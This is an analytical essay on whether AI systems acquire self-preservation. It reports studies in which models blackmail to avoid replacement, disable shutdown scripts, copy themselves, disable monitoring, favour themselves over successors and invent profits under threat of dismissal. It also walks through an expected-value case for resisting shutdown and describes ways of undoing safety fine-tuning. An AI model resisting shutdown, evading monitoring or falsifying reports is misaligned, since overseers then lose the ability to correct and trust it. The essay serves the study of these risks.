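The philosopher David Hull objected that evolution needs two kinds of unit. Replicators, such as genes, get copied. Interactors, such as whole animals, interact with their environment, and their success or failure determines which replicators spread. Some genetic elements multiply within a genome even though they disrupt how it works, and a biologist has to look at both the element and the genome to understand the conflict. Grzankowski and colleagues regard tokens as similar to genes, because a model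 assembles its answers from them but this assembly does not explain how the answers are organised. A model trained to discuss baseball and a model trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why only one of them can explain how to whisk an egg.

They also point to a mathematical connection between learning and selection. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each possible response $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the learner chooses it with probability

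$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A successful response gains weight. If two responses each have weight 1, each has a probability of one half. If the first succeeds and gains 1, its probability rises to two thirds. The same arithmetic describes a successful type becoming more common in a population if the weights are numbers of animals. The response doesn't have to aim at becoming more common in either case. The paper extends the comparison to learning the next token, but this is a stretch. The comparison fits post-training better, because pretraining adjusts the model towards a known answer instead of rewarding whatever it tried.

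They also argue that later training can change what a language model is for. They compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer developed it for that use, adding colours and moulds. Developers similarly go on to train language models to answer questions and give advice. WD-40, by contrast, was meant to displace water from machine parts, and many people now use it as a lubricant. Grzankowski and colleagues would still call it a water displacer, because they find little evidence that the company has reworked the basic formula for lubrication.

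If they are right, a function is not secondary just because it was added late. But their argument is about functions, and a thing can have a function without having aims, as Play-Doh does. The argument shows that "next-token predictor" is an incomplete description of an assistant, but not that the assistant wants to assist or to do anything else.

### Why prediction is not a rival drive

The objection most weakens the middle of the four-premise argument. Pretraining on prediction shaped every weight, but that describes how the weights got their values. It left abilities throughout the system, such as grammar, facts about tigers, and a way of counting characters. The premise about removal may well be true of these abilities, but they are no obstacle to a survival aim, because a system that wanted to keep running could use all of them. Knowledge of grammar does not compete with a wish to survive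 the way hunger competes with fear in a rat that smells a cat.

By analogy with Turner's test, a chatbot with a drive to predict would prefer a dull conversation that it could predict perfectly to a useful one that it could not, and it would try to make its users repeat themselves. Pretraining gives a model no practice at this, because the text is fixed in advance and a prediction never alters what comes next. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also doubt that an AI trained to predict very well would care only about prediction. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect it to develop strange pursuits of its own instead. That expectation needs a separate argument, because a trained system might have aims unrelated to its training criterion or, like the bottle cap, no aims at all.

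Producing one token at a time also does not restrict what a system can pursue. A model that disables a shutdown script does so by producing tokens. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models work by predicting the next token, but notes that a model connected to software tools can use the same predictions to choose actions. GeneGPT, a language model that can query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

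### The machinery that evolution did produce

A defender of the biological argument can accept all this and still point to a difference. Evolution gave animals hunger, fear and pain rather than a wish for fitness, and below those the enzymes and membrane pumps that keep cells alive. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* uses hunger as an example. Evolution supplied the hunger, and Alexander worked out how to satisfy it by opening a fridge and eating a slice of cheese. He also wants children, though not enough to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. So human aims have drifted from fitness, but many are still things that used to go with leaving descendants, and staying alive is prominent among them.

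A simple calculation explains why. Suppose an animal reaches breeding age with probability $s$ and, if it does, has $b$ offspring on average. Its expected number of offspring is

$$W = s\,b$$

A mutation that raises $s$ from 0.50 to 0.55 increases $W$ by 10 per cent, as much as one that raises $b$ by 10 per cent. Selection therefore favours improvements in survival whether they come from a change to an enzyme, a reflex or a fear.

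The next-token loss contains nothing like $s$, which fits Drexler's observation that training can continue without any individual system preserving itself. Turner's point that selection for an outcome also selects for whatever the outcome requires helps the defender here. Unlike leaving offspring, which requires an animal to stay alive for a while, predicting text requires no effort to stay in existence. It requires grammar, general knowledge and sometimes a count of characters.

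This argument is better than the four-premise one, and the critics' reply does not rebut it for pretraining alone. The argument has two weak points outside pretraining.

Alexander's own caveat points to one of them. He admits that comparing evolution with next-token prediction mixes two levels, since evolution's proper counterpart is the AI company. The biological argument mixes the same two levels. If predictive coding is correct, prediction also shapes connections throughout the human brain, yet people have strong survival drives. Those drives come from the genome, a level further out. So a system shaped throughout by prediction can still have a survival drive if something else supplies one.

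Steven Byrnes would also deny that brains and models learn in the same way. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) attributes the competent behaviour of brains entirely to reinforcement learning and that of present language models largely to imitation. This difference favours the defender, because an animal's rewards include food and relief from pain, which depend on the state of its body, while a model that imitates text has no such signals.

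The other weak point is that AI companies do select, as in Boudry's comparison with domestic animals. A pattern of behaviour inside a model can therefore persist or disappear depending on what it leads the model to do. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a possible "influence-seeker", a pattern that favours whatever actions will preserve its own influence on the model. Such a pattern would be a real counterpart to a survival mechanism, but it remains hypothetical, and a pattern can also last because it is useful, as the character count does. The same essay observes that present models still behave much as pretraining left them, which suggests that this kind of selection has had limited effect so far.

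Unlike natural selection, AI training also starts with pretraining on human writing, which *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* counts among the notable differences between the two. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn from this writing to simulate many characters, some of whom will presumably want to live.

The analogy can therefore support the claim that next-token training gives no reason to expect the layers of survival machinery found in a rat, but not the claim that a survival aim from some other source would be weak. A rat that loses its appetite still has pain, fear and reflexes to protect it, whereas a model with a fine-tuned aversion to shutdown might have nothing else that promotes its survival. How easily the aversion could be removed would then depend on how far fine-tuning had spread it through the weights, which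 only experiments on models can measure.

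## The view that self-preservation appears without being trained for

An AI system might come to avoid shutdown even if nobody trained it to. It could work out that it has to keep running to finish a task, or it could pick up a desire to survive from the human writing it learned from. The first idea is much older than today's language models.

### Staying in operation as a means to an end

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines and copy itself. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gave a shorter version of the reasoning, which is that a robot whose goal is to play good chess will play none once it is off, so it should try to stay on. By this reasoning, a robot with no fear of death would still try to avoid shutdown if it had a goal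 and enough foresight to see that shutdown would prevent it from reaching that goal.

Suppose a system values a finished task at 1 and an unfinished one at 0. It has a 0.9 chance of finishing if it keeps running and no chance if somebody stops it. Avoiding the stop has a downside of 0.1, perhaps in time or effort. Accepting the stop is worth 0, while avoiding it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The system does better by avoiding the stop if it values compliance at less than 0.8.

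This example makes some convenient assumptions. More generally, let $p$ be the chance that somebody will stop the system if it does nothing about it, $q$ its chance of finishing the task if it keeps running, and $s$ the chance that someone else will finish the task if it stops. Let $c$ be the cost of avoiding the stop and $v$ the value the system places on compliance. Its gain from avoiding the stop is

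$$G = p\,(q - s) - c - v$$

The example has $p = 1$, $q = 0.9$, $s = 0$ and $c = 0.1$, so the gain is $0.8 - v$. If the chance of a stop is one in ten, the gain is slightly negative even with $v = 0$, and the system should keep working rather than resist. The same is true if a stop is certain but a replacement would finish the task with probability 0.85. A goal therefore gives a system a reason to resist shutdown only in some circumstances.

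*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public argument from 2019 prompted by *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay by Zador and LeCun. In that argument, Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and it has a button that disables the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off. He was right about his example, but only because pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward. When $c$, $v$ and $s$ are all zero, any chance of being switched off is enough to make pressing the button the best plan.

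Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because those goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. Survival is one of these if the final goal extends into the future. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower has to hold back. For example, filing a tax return saves most people trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

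Bostrom's comparison also shows why this kind of self-preservation is hard to classify as built in or added on. A system with no stored disposition to survive could work out during each task that it should keep running, just as a taxpayer works out that filing is worthwhile. To remove the behaviour, developers would have to change the goals or knowledge behind it, or make the system value compliance more. Training the system not to talk about survival would leave the reasoning intact.

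Bostrom considered the preservation of goals even more fundamental than survival. Software can move between machines or run as several copies, so the loss of one copy may not matter if another carries on with the same goal. This also gives a system a reason to propagate, because if two copies each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being stopped, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one will continue. A system might also accept shutdown readily if its successor shared its goals.

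Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents must protect their goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask which choices are rational for an agent with random desires, and found a bias towards keeping those desires and towards leaving less to chance. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This objection doesn't affect the argument for staying switched on, because a chess robot facing shutdown still has the goal of playing chess.

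This view also has a mathematical version. Alex Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that optimal policies tend to keep options open, as Migliarini and colleagues recount, and a system that is off has no options. But an optimal policy is the best possible way of earning a given reward, and training need not produce one. Turner later argued that a trained system need not even pursue reward. The theorem does not show whether a language model has any goal beyond the current request.

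### Learning to want survival from human writing

A language model could also resist shutdown because the characters it learned to imitate would do so. Human writing is full of people who beg for their lives, hide from their enemies or lie to stay out of danger. It also contains machines that behave the same way. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, then pleads with the survivor as he removes its memory. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, starts a war to stop people from shutting it down. Anthropic researchers have partly blamed text of this kind for blackmail by Claude.

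Maarten Boudry explains the blackmail test in this way in his Human Progress essay on HAL. He calls the set-up ham-fisted. Every detail pointed towards blackmail, and sympathetic colleagues wrote about the planned shutdown as if it were a friend's execution. A desperate attempt to survive, he argues, was a natural continuation of that story.

Self-preservation that comes from planning would lead to different behavior than self-preservation that comes from imitation. A system that wants to survive only to finish its task has no reason to resist shutdown once the task is done, whereas a system imitating a character might keep pleading because the character would. Most people in books want to live for its own sake, so imitation could give a model something like a final goal of survival. It could also do the opposite, since literature has plenty of loyal servants and captains who go down with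 their ships. Which character the model imitates would depend heavily on how the scene begins.

The two explanations can also combine, because public writing about AI includes Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot. A model that has read about them could reproduce the argument for resisting shutdown and act on it without having worked it out for itself.

### The objection that this projects animal motives onto machines

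In their Scientific American essay, Zador and LeCun distinguish intelligence from the desire to dominate. They argued that intelligence, like horns, helps an animal pursue its goals but doesn't supply them. People associate intelligence with power because their primate ancestors used intelligence to get power. But orangutans are highly intelligent and live mostly alone, and female elephants form cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies.

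The point that AI systems did not evolve is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence by itself creates a love of power, but Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell do not rely on that idea. Bostrom first warns against attributing human motives to machines, then argues that a machine without them could still have reasons to survive. The fact that a system did not evolve would rule out self-preservation only if evolution were its only possible source.

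LeCun and Zador made more direct objections in the debate. LeCun said that the robot's interest in survival would end once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards. Zador thought that attacking people was a poor plan because they might retaliate. In the formula above, a finished task removes any benefit from staying on, safeguards increase $v$, and retaliation increases $c$. These objections show that sensible design could change the result of the calculation, not that the calculation is wrong.

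Russell replied that developers often choose the wrong objective, and gave the example of social media platforms that maximised clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped years earlier, which Russell took as an admission that the objective had been wrong. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who was moderating, thought they differed mainly over how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, and that Russell would not.

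LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than hard-wired ones. If that were true of AI systems, self-preservation that appears without training would be a minor concern. His evidence was that solitary animals such as orangutans do not try to dominate, but that is weak evidence about how a machine with a clear reason to keep running would behave. An instrumental goal can be as strong as the goal it serves, as when someone who dislikes exercise runs to catch the last train home.

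Boudry's proposed safeguard is to make an AI system's goals conditional, so that it pursues a task only while it is running and always subject to new instructions. Developers might add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces its reward to zero. In the worked example, such a rule would succeed if developers always detected resistance. If they detect it with probability $d$, resisting is worth

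$$(1-d)\times 0.9 - 0.1$$

which is positive whenever $d$ is below about 0.89. The rule also shapes the system only through training, and a system trained under a rule need not adopt it as its own aim.

Boudry's example of a chess program that does nothing to avoid losing power just before checkmate is a weaker argument than it looks, because the program only examines moves on a board and has no information about its power supply. Omohundro's imaginary robot acts in the world and can predict its own shutdown. An AI agent that reads email and edits files is closer to the robot, though it may still lack the robot's lasting goal.

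The objection that people are projecting human motives onto AI is even weaker against the argument that models learn self-preserving behaviour by imitating people. Unlike a calculator, a system trained to reproduce human writing may well reproduce the behaviour that human motives lead to. Boudry largely accepts this. He denies that current models have a stable wish to survive, but thinks their role-play is close enough to real deception that nobody should give them unrestricted access to email or bank accounts.

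### Shutdown tests

Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test in 2025. According to Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, they placed 16 models from several companies in a simulated office and gave them ordinary business tasks. The researchers then told the models that they faced replacement, having deliberately removed the less harmful ways of responding. Most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage or something similar in at least some runs. Explicitly instructing them not to do so made the behaviour less common but did not eliminate it. Claude was also much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning.

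Palisade Research tested models in a less dramatic situation, using much the same mathematics problems and shutdown script as Fangcun AI's later test. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still disabled or rewrote the script in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda criticised the test, suggesting that models might simply have received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let the script run. The large drop in o3's resistance supports this explanation. It explains Grok 4 less well, because Grok 4 still interfered in about 90 per cent of runs after Palisade made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else.

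Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. That information doesn't affect whether they can finish the mathematics, so neither conflicting instructions nor interest in the task explains the increase very well. A wish to survive would explain it, but so would imitation, because permanent shutdown sounds more like death.

For propagation, the most relevant test is Apollo Research's 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1. Apollo gave the model a strongly worded goal and let it find out that it would be replaced. Chin reports that o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement in about 2 per cent of runs, and tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent. Without the strong wording, attempts to disable monitoring fell below 1 per cent. Apollo presented the results as evidence of what o1 could do, not of how it normally behaves. The copying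 was also a way to avoid replacement, so it is not evidence of a tendency to propagate for its own sake.

### Judging one's own replacement

The two-role benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues is a better test of the instrumental explanation. In its 1,000 upgrade decisions, the proposed successor scored higher on average than the system in use, usually by only a few percentage points. The researchers counted self-preservation only when a model kept the old system while playing the incumbent but replaced it while playing the candidate. A model could therefore reject an upgrade as too small in both roles without affecting its score.

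Grok 4 Fast reversed itself in this way in 77.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.2 in 61.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 3.5 per cent. The researchers also asked models to judge the systems as outsiders. The candidates' verdicts mostly agreed with the outsiders', and the distortion came mainly from the incumbents.

Concern for the task is a poor explanation for the bias, because the successor would probably do the work better. In the formula, $s$ is greater than $q$, so staying gains nothing. More reasoning also reduced the bias. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed it in 69.8 per cent of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 37.9 per cent at its highest. If the models were calculating that they needed to survive, one would expect more reasoning to increase the bias, since Bostrom predicts that more intelligent agents will be better at recognising reasons to survive.

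However, models that reason at length may realise they are being tested. When the researchers told the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated, its score fell from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent. The score of the version without extended reasoning hardly changed.

A model with the same weights argues for keeping the incumbent in one conversation and for replacing it in the next, so it is protecting whichever role the prompt assigns to it. This is more like role-play than a desire to preserve those particular weights. It could still cause trouble, because a working AI agent always has some role. The bias persisted in several models even when the researchers described the incumbent as a security risk.

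A low score does not necessarily show good judgement either. In a version with real products and published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any challenger, including some whose results were worse than its own. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that its safety training had made it too deferential.

### Survival pressure and "inner thoughts"

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 cases written with the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each case put an AI system in a crisis that threatened its existence and offered two choices. One was lawful and ethical but might lead to shutdown, and the other protected the system at other people's expense. Each model was prompted to choose twice, once in a "superficial thought" to show users and once in a hidden "inner thought" that would guide its real actions.

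GPT-5 Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 per cent of its superficial thoughts and 92.7 per cent of its inner ones. Lu and colleagues interpret such gaps as concealment. But asking for a character's public statement and secret thoughts tends to suggest that the two should differ, and a model could treat the request as fiction writing. One version of Qwen3-30B showed the opposite pattern, choosing the harmful option in 25.3 per cent of its superficial thoughts and 1.3 per cent of its inner ones.

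A simpler version of the test supports the fictional reading. Lu and colleagues kept the threat to the system the same and changed only how they asked about it. When they asked for a single choice, Llama 3.1 8B chose the harmful option in 4.1 per cent of cases, compared with 45.9 per cent in its inner thoughts. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 8.2 and 25.8 per cent.

Some of their other results fit the instrumental account better. Adding a paragraph about the importance of the mission raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices from 8.2 to 46.4 per cent. But the paragraph also included a warning that the model would be an inactive and useless entity after shutdown, so it is impossible to tell whether the mission or the threat caused the increase.

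Lu and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation. Strengthening it made harmful choices more common, and weakening it made them less common. This is evidence that something inside the models influences these choices, in addition to the wording of the prompt. But it doesn't show that the models want to survive, because a model playing a frightened character might produce the same pattern.

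In a separate experiment, four models prepared a company's accounts after being warned that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. They reported the profitable years accurately but often invented profits in later, loss-making years. Each model ran the exercise only five times, so a reported rate of 80 per cent means four runs. The experiment also compared good years with bad ones, rather than models with and without a threat of dismissal, so a general tendency to make bad accounts look better could have produced the same result.

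### Four explanations for similar behaviour

A model that resists shutdown could have survival as a final goal, be trying to finish its task, be playing a role, or have misunderstood what its instructions allow. A single test rarely shows which explanation is right, but changing the test should affect the model's behavior differently under each one.

| Change to the test | Final goal | Means to a task | Role-play | Ambiguous instructions |
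|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another system will finish the task | Still resists | Stops resisting | Depends on the story | Probably stops resisting |
| A clear order to allow shutdown | May still resist | Resists less if it values obedience | Resists less if the character would obey | Stops resisting |
| The same facts in dull language | Still resists | Still resists | Resists less | Little change |

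Palisade's clearer orders belong in the second row. Migliarini and colleagues also tried a clearer order. When they directly instructed the ordinary Qwen3-30B to accept replacement, its score fell from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent. Misunderstanding therefore cannot explain all of the behaviour, but any of the other three explanations could account for the rest. The switch from inner thoughts to a single choice is closest to the third row, and the sharp fall that followed it suggests role-play. Models may resist for different reasons, and a single model may have more than one.

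*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might make AI systems hard to control. Three reviewers separately scored whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and applied outside the laboratory. Its conclusion was similarly cautious: self-preservation was "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

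That judgement rests on only two studies. One is the office experiment by Lynch and colleagues, in which models sometimes justified their actions by citing the good of the company rather than their own survival. The other is a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in which a model behaved differently when it believed that training would change its values. The effect shrank considerably when the researchers removed explicit information about that threat. Uuk and colleagues concluded that role-play and instruction-following could explain both results. They also noted that neither study looked for quieter forms of self-preservation, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources well before any threat.

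The evidence on propagation was weaker still. Uuk and colleagues rated autonomous replication, the ability to create and maintain copies without help, as "speculative" because one study supported it and another gave evidence against it. Their search ended in August 2025 and covered older models, so it provides little evidence about what current systems can do. It also doesn't include the two-role benchmark or the survival-pressure study.

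### A proposed test for final and instrumental goals

Christopher Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, tried to separate the two kinds of goal by measurement. Simulated agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid that contained a goal square and a shutdown trap. Type A agents maximised the time they could expect to stay alive, and Type B agents maximised their reward from the task:

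$$\text{A: } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right] \qquad \text{B: } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_t\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\text{alive}_t]$ is 1 while the agent is running and 0 afterwards, $r_t$ is its reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight.

Altman then used a quantum Boltzmann machine, a statistical model that despite its name runs on an ordinary computer, to encode each agent's recorded path in eight hidden units. Altman calculated an entropy for half of these units and expected it to be higher for agents that valued survival for its own sake. A test that combined this entropy with three other measures and two filters against repetitive movement classified the agents with 100 per cent accuracy on 30 paths of each type. As Altman gradually changed an agent's objective from the task to survival, the entropy generally rose,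 with a correlation of 0.934.

The method was less reliable in other tests. It misclassified agents designed to mimic the survival type in 40 to 75 per cent of cases. The difference in entropy almost disappeared on a 50-by-50 grid, and the trained method failed when Altman applied it to a simple corridor. Altman describes the method as a first step that is not yet ready for use.

There is also a problem with what the entropy means. Altman interprets it as a measure of how tightly the two halves of the hidden units are coupled, but the paper gives their energy as

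$$H(v) = -\sum_j a_j(v)\,h_j - \Gamma\sum_j \sigma_j^x$$

where $v$ is the recorded input, $a_j(v)$ is its effect on unit $j$, $\Gamma$ is a fixed strength, and $h_j$ and $\sigma_j^x$ each involve unit $j$ alone. No term connects one hidden unit to another. For any given input the units are therefore independent, and the entropy of one half is the sum of the entropies of its separate units. It measures how random those units are, not how closely the halves are linked.

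The hidden units also belong to the measuring model, not to the agent under study. Altman starts from the problem that agents with different goals can behave alike, but the method uses only a record of the agent's behaviour and surroundings, so two agents with identical records would get identical scores whatever their goals. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the situation until their behaviour differed, for example by setting a task that an agent could complete only by shutting itself down. An agent that wanted to survive only to finish its work would then shut itself down.

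## Whether fine-tuning changes a model deeply or only at the surface

Developers need to know whether more training would remove a model's reluctance to accept shutdown, wherever that reluctance comes from. If the argument from biology is right, anything fine-tuning adds to a finished model will be narrow and easy to remove. The evidence for this is mixed, and most of it concerns behaviour unrelated to survival, such as refusing harmful requests or reacting to a secret phrase.

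### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from a group at Peking University, offers a mathematical reason to expect the effects of fine-tuning to be fragile. It proposes that language models are elastic, meaning that a pretrained model resists change and a fine-tuned one reverts towards its pretraining behaviour with further training. "Alignment" here means the fine-tuning that gives a model its intended behaviour.

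Their theory treats training as compression. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit and one with probability 0.125 takes 3. The average number of bits per token is the next-token loss in different units, so a model with a lower loss compresses the text better.

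Suppose that one model compresses two datasets together: $N_1$ tokens of pretraining text at a cost of $C_1$ bits each, and $N_2$ tokens of alignment examples at $C_2$ bits each. The best model makes the total, $N_1C_1 + N_2C_2$, as small as possible. If a developer then adds a little new data, the model shifts slightly to fit it. Near a minimum a small shift hardly changes the total, just as a short step at the bottom of a valley hardly changes one's height. Whatever one dataset loses, the other therefore gains:

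$$N_1\,\Delta C_1 + N_2\,\Delta C_2 \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta C_2 \approx -k\,\Delta C_1 \quad\text{with}\quad k = \frac{N_1}{N_2}$$

The cost per token changes $k$ times as much for the alignment examples as for the pretraining text.

The experimental models that Tice and colleagues trained saw 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning, a ratio $k$ of about 137. If training on new data that conflicts with the fine-tuning examples lowers a model's loss on pretraining text by 0.001 bits per token, it raises the loss on the fine-tuning examples by about 0.137 bits per token. Over 100 tokens, a passage of pretraining text becomes 7 per cent more probable, while an answer from the fine-tuning set becomes about 13,000 times less probable. Only about 150,000 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning conversations concerned safety. If those conversations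 were of average length, $k$ for safety alone would be nearer 2,000.

Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force $F$ pulls on both springs, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness $s$:

$$F = s_1\,\Delta l_1 = s_2\,\Delta l_2$$

Pretraining is the stiff spring. If it is 137 times as stiff as the other, it stretches only 1/137 as far.

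The ratio holds up, but the published theorem has a flaw. Ji and colleagues derive the ratio through a longer calculation, which assumes that patterns in each dataset follow a heavy-tailed distribution. They conclude that adding new data changes both losses in the same direction. This is impossible when the addition is small enough, because it would mean the total loss could already have been lower before the data was added. The error arises because their proof drops a term as large as the ones it keeps. With the sign corrected, the theory no longer predicts that all further training weakens alignment. New data that resembles the alignment examples would strengthen their effect, while slightly worsening the model's fit to the pretraining text.

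The calculation also treats the model as having learned from all its data at once, so shuffling the fine-tuning examples into the pretraining text would give the same answer. A behaviour learned from four billion tokens of stories about machines that want to live would be just as fragile if the stories came in the middle of pretraining as at the end. In this theory, fragility therefore depends on how much data supports a behaviour, not on when the model saw that data. The theory helps the biological argument only because developers happen to use much less data in the later stages.

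### Experiments on springing back

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. They split each of three datasets, covering general instructions, truthful answers and safe conversation, into three equal parts and saved a snapshot of the model after training on each part. Then they trained earlier snapshots to imitate the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Training later snapshots to imitate earlier ones gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

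The 27 out of 27 result is weaker evidence than it looks. If an earlier snapshot writes more predictable answers, imitating it will produce a lower loss even if nothing pulls the model back towards pretraining.

The rebound experiments are more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind, either positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more examples of the first kind started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The decline was steep at first, then levelled off. The researchers infer that the models were returning to their pretraining behaviour and that the change slowed as they approached it.

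Bigger models rebounded more. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost their fine-tuned behaviour faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining showed the same pattern, with more pretraining producing a stronger rebound. If this continued at much larger scales, fine-tuned behaviour would become less durable as developers built bigger models on more data.

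But the second round of training taught the models the opposite of what they had just learned, so the fall in their scores is unsurprising. A better test would use unrelated material in the second round. A 2026 experiment tested for elasticity and found none.

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to refuse harmful requests, using four sets of refusals that ranged from a single fixed template to a wide variety of styles. They then trained the models on ordinary, unrelated instructions. Safety still declined, and from the same starting level it declined faster in models that had learned from more uniform refusals.

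Their theory predicts this. In its simplest form, if $S$ is the probability of a safe answer, each step of fine-tuning changes it in proportion to

$$S(1-S)\,\bigl[\,D - S\,n_{+} + (1-S)\,n_{-}\,\bigr]$$

where $D$ is the pull of the new data, and $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ measure how narrow the model's safe and unsafe answers are. Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. A model that opens every refusal with the same token has $n_{+} = 1$, and one that chooses evenly among ten openings has $n_{+} = 0.1$. At $S = 0.9$, the term that drags safety down is 0.9 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. On this account, fragility comes from monotonous training as well as from late training, and a developer can do something about monotony.

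The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the examples used. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,000 harmless examples from a public collection of instructions. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 2.1 per cent of the time with the original model and 12.7 per cent after fine-tuning on a random selection. The rate was 18.4 per cent with the examples that called for the largest changes to the weights, and 5.8 per cent with examples from the middle of the range. Many of the disruptive examples had a very short answer where the assistant would normally write a long one.

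The disruptive examples also moved the model's predictions closer to those of its pretrained version, as expected from elasticity. But when Bach and colleagues tested whether these examples also pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values, they found only modest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.41, and only in the final layer. The damage from benign fine-tuning can therefore vary widely, and an experiment with only one harmless dataset may give a misleading estimate of durability.

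### Safety training and the first words of an answer

Before this work on elasticity, researchers had noticed that safety training often affects only the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent. When they began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. For Gemma 7B it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent.

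The base models could already continue a refusal once it had begun, because their training text contained many refusals. Safety training could therefore succeed just by making the opening words more likely, and that seems to be largely what it did. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues also found that the probabilities the base and chat versions gave to the tokens of a harmful answer differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. When an answer had begun harmfully, the safety-trained models often continued it, and their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 per cent.

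Six updates on 100 harmful examples were enough to undo the training, raising the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. If a model learned from all its data at once, 100 more examples among trillions of tokens would barely change it. The order of training evidently matters a great deal, and the most recent training has far more influence than its share of the data would suggest.

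In these experiments, "deep" refers to how far into the answer a change reaches, not how many weights or layers are involved. A habit could affect only the first five tokens and still depend on every layer. The finding still supports the biological argument in another way, because it shows that safety training produced a shortcut that relies on something pretraining had already supplied.

Later work has qualified this claim. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined safety-trained models partway through harmful answers and reports that their internal activity separates harmful answers from harmless ones increasingly well as the answer gets longer. This signal is faint at the ordinary words of the answer but becomes clear when the researchers insert the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn. The models could apparently detect harm throughout an answer, but this affected what they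 wrote mainly at the beginning.

Developers can also train refusals to reach further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference tuning with a staged version, measuring how strongly each suppressed the text of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with ordinary tuning and 9.0 with the staged version. Both methods are forms of post-training, so training late does not inevitably produce the shallowness that Qi and colleagues found.

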